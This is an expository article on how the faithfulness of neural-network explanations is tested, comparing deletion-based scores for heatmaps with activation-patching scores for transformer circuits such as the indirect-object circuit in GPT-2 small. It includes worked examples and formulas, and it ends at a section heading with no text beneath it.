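# Faithfulness tests for circuit explanations and for heatmaps compared

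## Heatmaps, circuits and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation of a neural network is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, but they do not choose how the finished network labels images or continues sentences, and nobody can simply read this off the weights. Researchers have to reconstruct the computation, and they need the notion of faithfulness because a reconstruction can look right and still be wrong.

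Heatmaps and circuits are two such reconstructions. A heatmap scores each part of an input (a pixel, or a token, which is a word or piece of a word) by its importance to one output. A circuit identifies the internal components that carry out one behaviour. Researchers test both in much the same way. They remove part of the input (for a heatmap) or part of the network's internal state (for a circuit), run the network again and see how much the output changes.

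### What a heatmap returns

The simplest heatmap is the gradient map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. Given an image and a class such as "dog", the map assigns each pixel the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly.

Gradients describe only small changes, and this causes trouble. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and the only input there is gets no importance at all. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, such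 as a black image, averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the toy network's input now scores 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but "sum-to-output completeness" is less ambiguous because circuit researchers use "completeness" for something else.

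Neither kind of map shows where in the network anything happened. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*: a heatmap can identify the parts of the input that a prediction depends on and still leave the processing in between unexplained.

### What a circuit is

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because every layer reads from it and adds its results back, while the stream itself does no processing. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the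 information at each position separately. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Components only add to the stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the original token's embedding and one term from each earlier component. This lets researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, usually heads and MLP layers but sometimes single neurons or learned features, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph that somebody claims is responsible for one behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the graph. Circuits need tests because this claim may be false.

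### Indirect object identification

The circuit that researchers have studied most is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the components the model uses for a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the correct next word is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. A person could solve every such prompt by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

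They measured the model's performance chiefly by the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$\text{logit difference} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with exactly that value, Mary is about 35 times as probable as John, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels anything that raises both equally, such as the grammar calling for a person at this point, and leaves what affects the choice between them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it can also expose components that push against the right answer.

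Comparing only the two names' logits ignores every other word in the vocabulary. Mary's logit beat John's on 99.3 per cent of the prompts that Wang and colleagues tried, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI in GPT-2 small as its test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. The second figure is presumably lower because the right name had to beat all other tokens, not just one. The same paper gives good reasons for continuing to use the task: the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and the experimenter controls how the templates vary.

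To find out which components matter, researchers pair the prompt with a corrupted version. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This sentence has the same structure as the original but uses three unrelated names, none repeated, so it no longer has a right answer. The model's run on the original prompt is called the clean run, and its run on the corrupted prompt is called the corrupted run.

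Ablation means overwriting an activation, the numbers a component outputs, so that it no longer carries the component's information about the input. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's activation on another input. Only the last kind is patching, also called resample ablation or interchange intervention. To patch an attention head on the flowers prompt, the experimenter runs the model on the Gary, Nora and Naomi prompt and stores the head's output, then runs the model on the John and Mary prompt and replaces the head's new output with the stored one. All later components compute as usual from the inputs they now receive. If the logit difference between Mary and John falls sharply, the head was carrying something about these names that the model used. Patching preserves the head's information about the sentence's grammar because the two prompts have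 the same grammar.

Researchers can also patch activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to find which of them restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising. It calls the version above, which finds the patches that break the behaviour, noising. A finer variant patches an edge, so that one chosen receiver gets the stored value while all other components still get the value computed in the current run.

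Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. When they patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Three of these copied names from the text into the prediction, while two others reduced the logit difference. Further rounds of patching led to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps match a procedure a person might use. Some heads mark the second "John" as a repeat, others shift the copying heads' attention away from John, and the copying heads then output Mary, the name they still attend to.

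### Faithful and merely plausible

That account is easy to follow and appealing, but neither quality is evidence that it is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction the field has used since, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many papers measured plausibility and reported it as faithfulness. They worried that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, will trust reasoning the model never followed.

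Usefulness is no more reliable as a sign of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because they can reject an answer when they see punctuation highlighted, though none of the maps reflects anything the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out answers labelled by people, since those bring in ideas about what the model *should* do.

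A plausible explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. For the flowers prompt, a heatmap that highlighted "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" would satisfy almost any reader, because those are the words a reader would look at. Circuits arguably make the mistake more tempting. Wang and colleagues chose the task in part because it can be solved by an algorithm that a person can state, and components named after its steps make a good story. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede that faithful explanations of network components are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and they list several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

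Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. An explanation approximates the model's computation and loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs. A critic can always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought such refutations had taught the field little. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Miller and colleagues take the same view of circuits.

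Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness, and most definitions have stayed informal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter one, in which an explanation is faithful only relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create. Few existing methods aim to meet the second condition. Even the first condition alone means that the same explanation can be faithful under one set of interventions and unfaithful under another.

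### Testing without an answer key

There is no true account of what a sizeable trained network computed, so faithfulness cannot be measured by comparing an explanation with one. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recalls that developers of heatmap methods at first compared their maps by eye, and that the paper introducing one popular method gave the lack of a ground truth as the reason. Visual comparison proved a poor safeguard, since several methods produced much the same heatmap for a trained network as for one with randomised weights.

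Comparing a heatmap with human annotations runs into the difficulty that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where their map gives weight to both the leaf and the insect. If someone has drawn a box around the butterfly, the leaf pixels count as errors. But the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly, in which case the map is right to include it. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish a bad map from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the image, so they relied on axioms instead.

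Circuits, like heatmaps, usually can't be checked against a known correct explanation. Sharkey and colleagues note that one is available for toy networks with hand-set weights and for networks compiled from simple programs. GPT-2 small learned to handle indirect objects from ordinary text, so nobody has a known program to compare a proposed circuit with.

An explanation implies predictions that researchers can check. If the tokens a heatmap scores highest did matter most, deleting them should change the output a lot, and deleting the lowest-scoring tokens should hardly change it. If a circuit is right, overwriting everything outside the circuit should leave the model preferring Mary to John by about the same margin as before (Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87 per cent of it).

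### What acting inside the model adds

Circuit researchers often call their tests causal, suggesting that heatmaps offer something weaker. Barez and colleagues place interpretability methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal, with mechanistic analysis at the causal end. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that most heatmap methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose.

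This warning is sound for claims about the world, but it does not apply to deletion tests. A high score for blood pressure in a diagnostic model does not show how the diagnosis would change if a doctor lowered the patient's blood pressure, because other measurements would change too. But an experimenter who blacks out a pixel and reruns the network changes one variable and keeps the rest of the input fixed, which is an intervention on the network in the same sense as patching a head. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, classify the two procedures as one technique, direct perturbation, applied to different objects. They add that researchers commonly evaluate both input scores and component scores by removing whatever scored highest and measuring the damage.

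Both kinds of test are causal, but they differ in how much they can detect. Deleting part of an input amounts to running the network on a different input, so the result can depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. Suppose one network computes $a(b + c)$ by adding $b$ and $c$ and then multiplying by $a$, while another computes $ab$ and $ac$ and then adds them. The two networks agree on every input, so no deletion test can tell them apart. A test that overwrites internal values can, because only the first network computes $b + c$ as an intermediate value.

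Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom of implementation invariance, which requires a method to produce identical heatmaps for any two networks that compute the same function. This is reasonable for a heatmap, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A circuit explanation that obeyed the same rule would be useless, because it could not describe how the two networks differ internally. Jacovi and Goldberg found that several existing tests of faithfulness rest on a related assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Circuit research has to reject this assumption. The difference in reasoning matters in practice because, as Barez and colleagues explain, two models can behave identically even though one relies on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut.

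Moving inside the model therefore makes it possible to ask how the network arrives at its output, but it is less clear that the usual circuit tests can show this. They typically overwrite the complement and then measure something like the logit difference at the output, which is also where a deletion test measures. A circuit might produce the right logit difference in a way that the full model does not. Patching also leaves the network in a mixed state, computing partly on John and Mary and partly on Gary, Nora and Naomi, which perhaps no single prompt would produce. The benefit of moving inside depends on how much of the internal computation can affect a test's result, and on whether a network in such a state still works as it does without intervention.

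## How the faithfulness of a heatmap is scored

The common faithfulness scores for heatmaps all come from deletion tests or close variants, in which the experimenter checks whether the output changes as one would expect from the heatmap.

A heatmap is only a list of numbers, so what to expect from it is not obvious. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the same list can serve as a ranking of the features, a selection of the important ones, or a prediction of how far the output will move when a feature changes. The selected set may be the part of the input that the model cannot do without, or a part that is enough by itself. Each score is based on one of these readings, so a heatmap can do well under one score and badly under another.

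### Removing features in order

An early test called pixel flipping worked on images with binary pixels and flipped them one at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and use the heatmap to rank the squares from the most relevant, $r_1$, downwards. At each step they fill the next square with random values and record the network's score for the class it originally predicted:

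$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

Here $g$ is the operation that overwrites a square. If the ranking is right, the class score should fall steeply at the start. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures the fall over $L$ steps, with the angle brackets standing for an average over images:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

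The AOPC is the original score minus the average height of the curve, so a high AOPC indicates a faithful heatmap. Samek and colleagues replaced squares with random values in 100 steps, which overwrote 15.7 per cent of each image, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. They chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. As a control, they also replaced squares in random order.

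Layer-wise relevance propagation scored best on three collections of 5,040 photographs each. This method passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at every layer. Samek and colleagues, some of whom had developed the method, argue that the test does not favour it, since overwriting squares has nothing to do with the rule for dividing up the score. Gradient maps did worse than random order on one collection. The classifier had been trained on a different set of photographs, and the researchers suspect that its gradients are uninformative on images unlike those.

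AOPC also depends on the network. In another experiment, AOPC tracked a small network's accuracy during training, so a low value can result from a poor network as well as a poor heatmap. It is safest to compare heatmaps of the same network on the same images.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, continue the removal until nothing of the image is left. Their deletion score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, plotted against the fraction of pixels removed. Their insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, again beginning with the highest-scoring ones:

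$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p\big(x^{\setminus t}\big)\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p\big(x^{t}\big)\,dt$$

The image $x^{\setminus t}$ is the original with the top-ranked fraction $t$ of its pixels removed, and $x^{t}$ is the blurred copy with those pixels restored. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The two tests use different replacement values for practical reasons. Restoring pixels onto a plain grey canvas creates sharp edges, so the classifier may classify an oval region as a balloon. Starting from a blurred image avoids those edges. Blurring does not work for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant.

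The RISE paper's own heatmap method, also called RISE, had the best deletion and insertion scores. For the image classifier ResNet50, it scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the network's gradients and internal activations. But RISE makes its heatmap by running the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averaging the masks, weighted by the resulting class scores. The tests also work by masking the image, so it is not surprising that RISE does well on them.

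Researchers still use deletion curves for current language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, from highest score to lowest, and measures the probability of the model's original output after each removal. The paper's method won all 40 comparisons, which used 500 examples from two question-answering datasets and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

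### Necessary and sufficient words

With text, researchers often want to know about a few words and not a full ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, define two scores for such a selection, which they call a rationale. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text, and $r$ the selected words. Then

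$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text with the selected words deleted. High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without these words, so they were necessary. Low sufficiency means that the words by themselves leave the model about as confident as before. (The name is unfortunate, as a *high* sufficiency score belongs to a selection that is *not* sufficient.) Both scores can be negative. On one reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency fell to −0.079 for selections by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The classifier was more confident with the extract than with the whole passage.

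To apply these scores to a heatmap, the experimenter has to select a set of words from it. DeYoung and colleagues take the $k$ highest-scoring words, where $k$ is the average length of the passages that human annotators marked as evidence in that dataset. Human judgement therefore affects this test of faithfulness, but only through the number of words selected. DeYoung and colleagues also report an average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, so that the result depends less on a single cut-off.

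The results for film reviews show how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Attention weights, which record how strongly the model drew on each position, were closer than LIME's scores to the passages people marked. But their average comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129 compared with 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, where the classifier performed poorly, LIME and attention were barely distinguishable from random scores on comprehensiveness.

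### Predicting the size of a change

Once a heatmap has fixed the order of the features, the sizes of its numbers make no difference to any of these scores. Doubling every number, or stretching the gap between first and second place, leaves the results as they were. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the numbers as predictions instead. Let $I$ be the vector of amounts that the experimenter subtracts from the input's features, and let $\phi$ be the heatmap. The predicted fall in the output is $I^\top\phi$, each feature's score times the amount removed, added up. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the predicted fall and the observed one:

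$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The experimenter chooses the distribution of $I$, and a perfect heatmap scores zero. Because the prediction is linear in $I$, infidelity is the mean squared error of a linear regression, and the heatmap with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit (provided the matrix below has an inverse):

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\big[I I^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\big]$$

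Yeh and colleagues show that this formula yields several familiar methods, depending on $I$. If $I$ is a tiny step in a single feature, the best heatmap approaches the gradient map. If $I$ removes one feature at a time, the formula leads to occlusion, which scores each feature by how far the output falls when that feature is removed. A particular distribution over sets of features leads to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. With one fixed baseline, the requirement reduces to sum-to-output completeness.

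The choice of perturbations strongly affects which heatmap scores best. When Yeh and colleagues removed random squares from ImageNet photographs, the heatmap they had fitted to this same perturbation had an infidelity of 0.04, while the other methods had between 0.15 and 0.25. They note that this was expected.

They also tested whether heatmaps with low infidelity help people see what a classifier relies on. They trained two classifiers to tell birds from frogs in images with a picture in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at heatmaps and guessed which half the classifier was using. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the lowest-infidelity heatmap, and between 47 and 53 per cent of the time with three others. The difference is large, but the perturbations in the experiment removed either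 the left or the right half of the image, which was the same distinction the participants had to make. An ordinary photograph has no such clear division to guide the choice of what to remove.

Newer work still treats a heatmap as a prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* bases its definition of faithfulness on this idea. It also uses the idea to criticize gradient methods, which estimate the effect of small changes, because masking a word is not a small change.

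### Two heatmaps for one short review

An invented example shows how the scores work and how they can disagree. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the following probabilities of being positive for the review "Never dull, charming" and for versions of it with words removed.

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| never, dull, charming | 0.95 |
| never, dull | 0.80 |
| never, charming | 0.45 |
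| dull, charming | 0.40 |
| charming | 0.90 |
| never | 0.35 |
| dull | 0.05 |
| (none) | 0.50 |

Heatmap A gives "charming" 0.6, "never" 0.3 and "dull" 0.1. Heatmap B gives "never" 0.5, "dull" 0.4 and "charming" 0.1.

A's top word is "charming", which alone keeps the probability at 0.90, so A's sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Deleting it leaves "never dull" at 0.80, so A's comprehensiveness is 0.15. B's top word, "never", gives 0.35 alone, for a sufficiency of 0.60. Deleting it leaves "dull, charming" at 0.40, for a comprehensiveness of 0.55. A does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and B does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

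For the deletion curve, the experimenter removes the words in order. Under A the probability runs 0.95, 0.80, 0.05, 0.50, and under B it runs 0.95, 0.40, 0.90, 0.50. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\tfrac{0.95}{2} + 0.80 + 0.05 + \tfrac{0.50}{2}\big) = 0.525$$

for A and 0.675 for B. Lower is better, so A wins, even though B's first deletion did far more damage. B's second deletion takes away "dull" and leaves "charming" by itself, and the probability jumps back up.

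Infidelity measures the gap between each heatmap's numbers and the observed falls in probability. Removing "never", "dull" or "charming" alone lowers the probability by 0.55, 0.50 or 0.15, respectively. B's numbers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so its mean squared gap is 0.005, compared with 0.142 for A.

| Score | Better if | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, top word | low | **0.05** | 0.60 |
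| Comprehensiveness, top word | high | 0.15 | **0.55** |
| Sufficiency, top two words | low | 0.50 | **0.15** |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | high | **0.90** | 0.05 |
| Deletion area | low | **0.525** | 0.675 |
| Infidelity, removing one word | low | 0.142 | **0.005** |
| Infidelity, removing two words | low | **0.044** | 0.274 |

Selecting two words instead of one reverses the ranking of the heatmaps on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and removing two words at a time reverses it on infidelity. This happens because "never" and "dull" amount to praise only as a pair, while a heatmap gives each word only one number. Such conflicts can also arise without negation. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model in which removing a feature never raises the output, yet infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different heatmap best.

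### Keeping the same amount of text

Deleting words leaves fragments that may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and it treats all the selected words alike, whatever their scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes removing part of each token's vector instead, with the amount set by the token's heatmap score. To test sufficiency, each element of the vector is kept with a probability equal to the score and otherwise set to zero, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about nine tenths of its vector. To test comprehensiveness, each element is kept with a probability of one minus the score.

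The scores were judged by how often each one rated a real heatmap above a random one. The rate improved from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, but even the best of the four scores rated the real heatmap higher only about half the time.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a further problem when they applied a later version of these soft scores to decoder-only language models. Such models, including Llama and Mistral, generate text one token at a time from the tokens before it. In this version the test keeps or zeroes each token's whole vector at random, with its score $s_i$ (between 0 and 1) as the probability of keeping it. It then compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token, $p$ on the intact text and $p'$ on the damaged one, by their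 Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

Write $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for this distance when the test keeps tokens according to their scores, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ when it drops them according to their scores, and $\Delta_0$ when it zeroes every token. The scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

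for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and here high values are good for both.

A heatmap full of large numbers has an unfair advantage because it keeps more of the text, and a model given more of the text stays closer to its original output. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients and similar methods kept about 20. The random heatmap had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, scored higher than random, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

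Their correction makes every heatmap keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. They raise all of a heatmap's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01, for example, would keep 30 per cent of a three-token text. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ they become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and keep about 47 per cent. Huang and Chan compute both scores for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The order of the tokens survives the change, but the relative sizes of their scores do not, so the corrected test judges a rescaled heatmap and not quite the one the method produced.

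With the correction, random scores drop to last place on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores (0.779) still do slightly better than attention (0.768) and two other methods on Llama. Grad-ELLM comes first with 0.919, but its lead depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the scores exceed 1 because damaging the text moved the output further than zeroing all of it. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly behind attention at 0.57. Huang and Chan also report that heatmaps generally beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above one half. They cannot tell whether the models need that much context or whether the heatmaps rank the wrong tokens highest.

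For comparison, they also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, but measured how often the predicted label flips instead of how far its probability falls. This reverses the scales, so a high deletion score and a low insertion score are now good, and the figures cannot be compared with those of Petsiuk and colleagues.

Removing a token also changes the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other. The output may therefore change because the patterns changed rather than because the token's content is gone. To control for this, Huang and Chan use a variant of the corrected test that holds the attention patterns at their values from the original run. On Llama, Grad-ELLM then falls from first place to seventh of nine on comprehensiveness.

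## How the faithfulness of a circuit is scored

A circuit is a selection of components or connections, so researchers can test it by removal, much as they test a selection of words. But the removal happens in the middle of a computation and affects how later components behave.

### One evaluation, step by step

To score a proposed circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the experimenter runs the model on the clean flowers prompt and replaces the output of every component outside the circuit with its stored output from the corrupted prompt about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Components inside the circuit compute as usual, but their inputs include corrupted outputs from outside. The score is the logit difference between Mary and John, averaged over many such pairs of prompts.

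If the circuit is a set of edges, the swap happens at the receiving end. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a component $v$ as a sum over all the components $u$ that feed it:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u} \; i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output in the corrupted run, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. If the circuit contains every edge, this gives the ordinary clean run, and if it contains none, the model behaves as if it were given the corrupted prompt.

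Ablating a node changes the input to every component that receives its output, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. Suppose a head sends something useful to one later head and something irrelevant to fifty others. A circuit made of edges can keep only the useful connection, but a circuit made of nodes has to keep all fifty-one or none. Searching over edges is a much larger search, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges.

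### Destroying the behaviour or restoring it

The experimenter can overwrite either the circuit or its complement, starting from either prompt. Overwriting destroys information when the run starts from the clean prompt (noising) and restores it when the run starts from the corrupted prompt (denoising).

| Prompt the model runs on | What the experimenter overwrites | Result if the circuit is right | What this tests |
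|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The complement, with corrupted values | The preference for Mary survives | Whether the circuit is enough by itself |
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The preference disappears | Whether the model needs the circuit |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The preference returns | Whether the circuit's signals are enough to restore the behaviour |
| Corrupted | The complement, with clean values | The preference does not return | Whether the rest of the model can restore the behaviour without the circuit |

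Noising the complement and denoising the circuit both test sufficiency, but noising the complement is stricter. Suppose a proposed circuit contains only the three heads that copy names into the prediction. Pasting their clean outputs into the corrupted run should restore much of the preference for Mary, because those outputs already favour her name. If the experimenter noises the complement instead, the three heads have to recompute their outputs with input from the heads that normally steer them away from John, which now carry information about three other people. The preference for Mary should mostly vanish, showing that the circuit is incomplete.

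*How to use and interpret activation patching* makes the same point with a small example, in which a head carries the word "Nobel" to a neuron that also reads the word "Peace". Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because neither the head nor either word is enough alone. Noising identifies the neuron, the head and both words. Denoising succeeds as soon as it restores a cross-section of the circuit, which is a set of points that all the relevant information passes through.

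Most published scores come from noising the complement. Some researchers also noise the circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call the resulting damage "kill" and note that it can be too low because other components take over when the circuit fails. It can also be high for the wrong reason, since some components support many tasks and corrupting them would ruin almost anything the model does. To correct for this, they corrupt the same components while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage on those tasks from the damage on the original task.

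### The normalised score

A logit difference of 3.3 means little until one knows what the full model scores and what is left when nothing works. The usual faithfulness score puts the circuit on a scale between the two. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference with the complement ablated, $m(M)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with everything ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

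If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, the result is

$$\frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.80$$

The plain ratio, 3.3 divided by 4.0, would be 0.825. It credits the circuit with the 0.5 that remains even when every component is ablated.

The same scale works for ablating the circuit. Suppose the logit difference falls to 1.2 when the experimenter corrupts the circuit and leaves the complement alone. Then the complement keeps (1.2 − 0.5)/3.5 = 0.20 of the behaviour, and kill is the remaining 0.80. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report the share kept, for which 0 is ideal. They call it completeness, which is a third meaning of that term. Their task was choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in Llama 3.1 8B, and they ablated by substituting average activations. About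 200 MLP neurons were enough to bring both scores close to their ideal values.

The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference in favor of Mary than the full model does. With a logit difference of 4.7, the circuit in the example would score 1.2, which reflects a stronger preference for Mary but a worse match to the full model. Similarly, DeYoung and colleagues' classifier was sometimes more confident with an extract than with the whole passage. A negative score means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. The software in Seth, Gosalia and colleagues' *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the score with its sign and rejects it as invalid if the denominator is close to zero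 or negative.

To compare the whole prediction and not only the two names, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the circuit's $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the full model and the circuit give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.70, John 0.10 and all other words together 0.20, while the circuit gives them 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60. Mary is seven times as probable as John in both cases, so the logit difference is identical and the normalised score is a perfect 1. The KL divergence (with natural logarithms, and treating the other words as one) is 0.33, because the circuit has moved 40 per cent of the probability to other words. KL divergence also doesn't need a designated wrong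 answer, so it can be used for any task. Its weakness is that it also rises when the circuit loses grammar and vocabulary that have nothing to do with choosing between the names, which the logit difference ignores.

### What the 87 per cent measures

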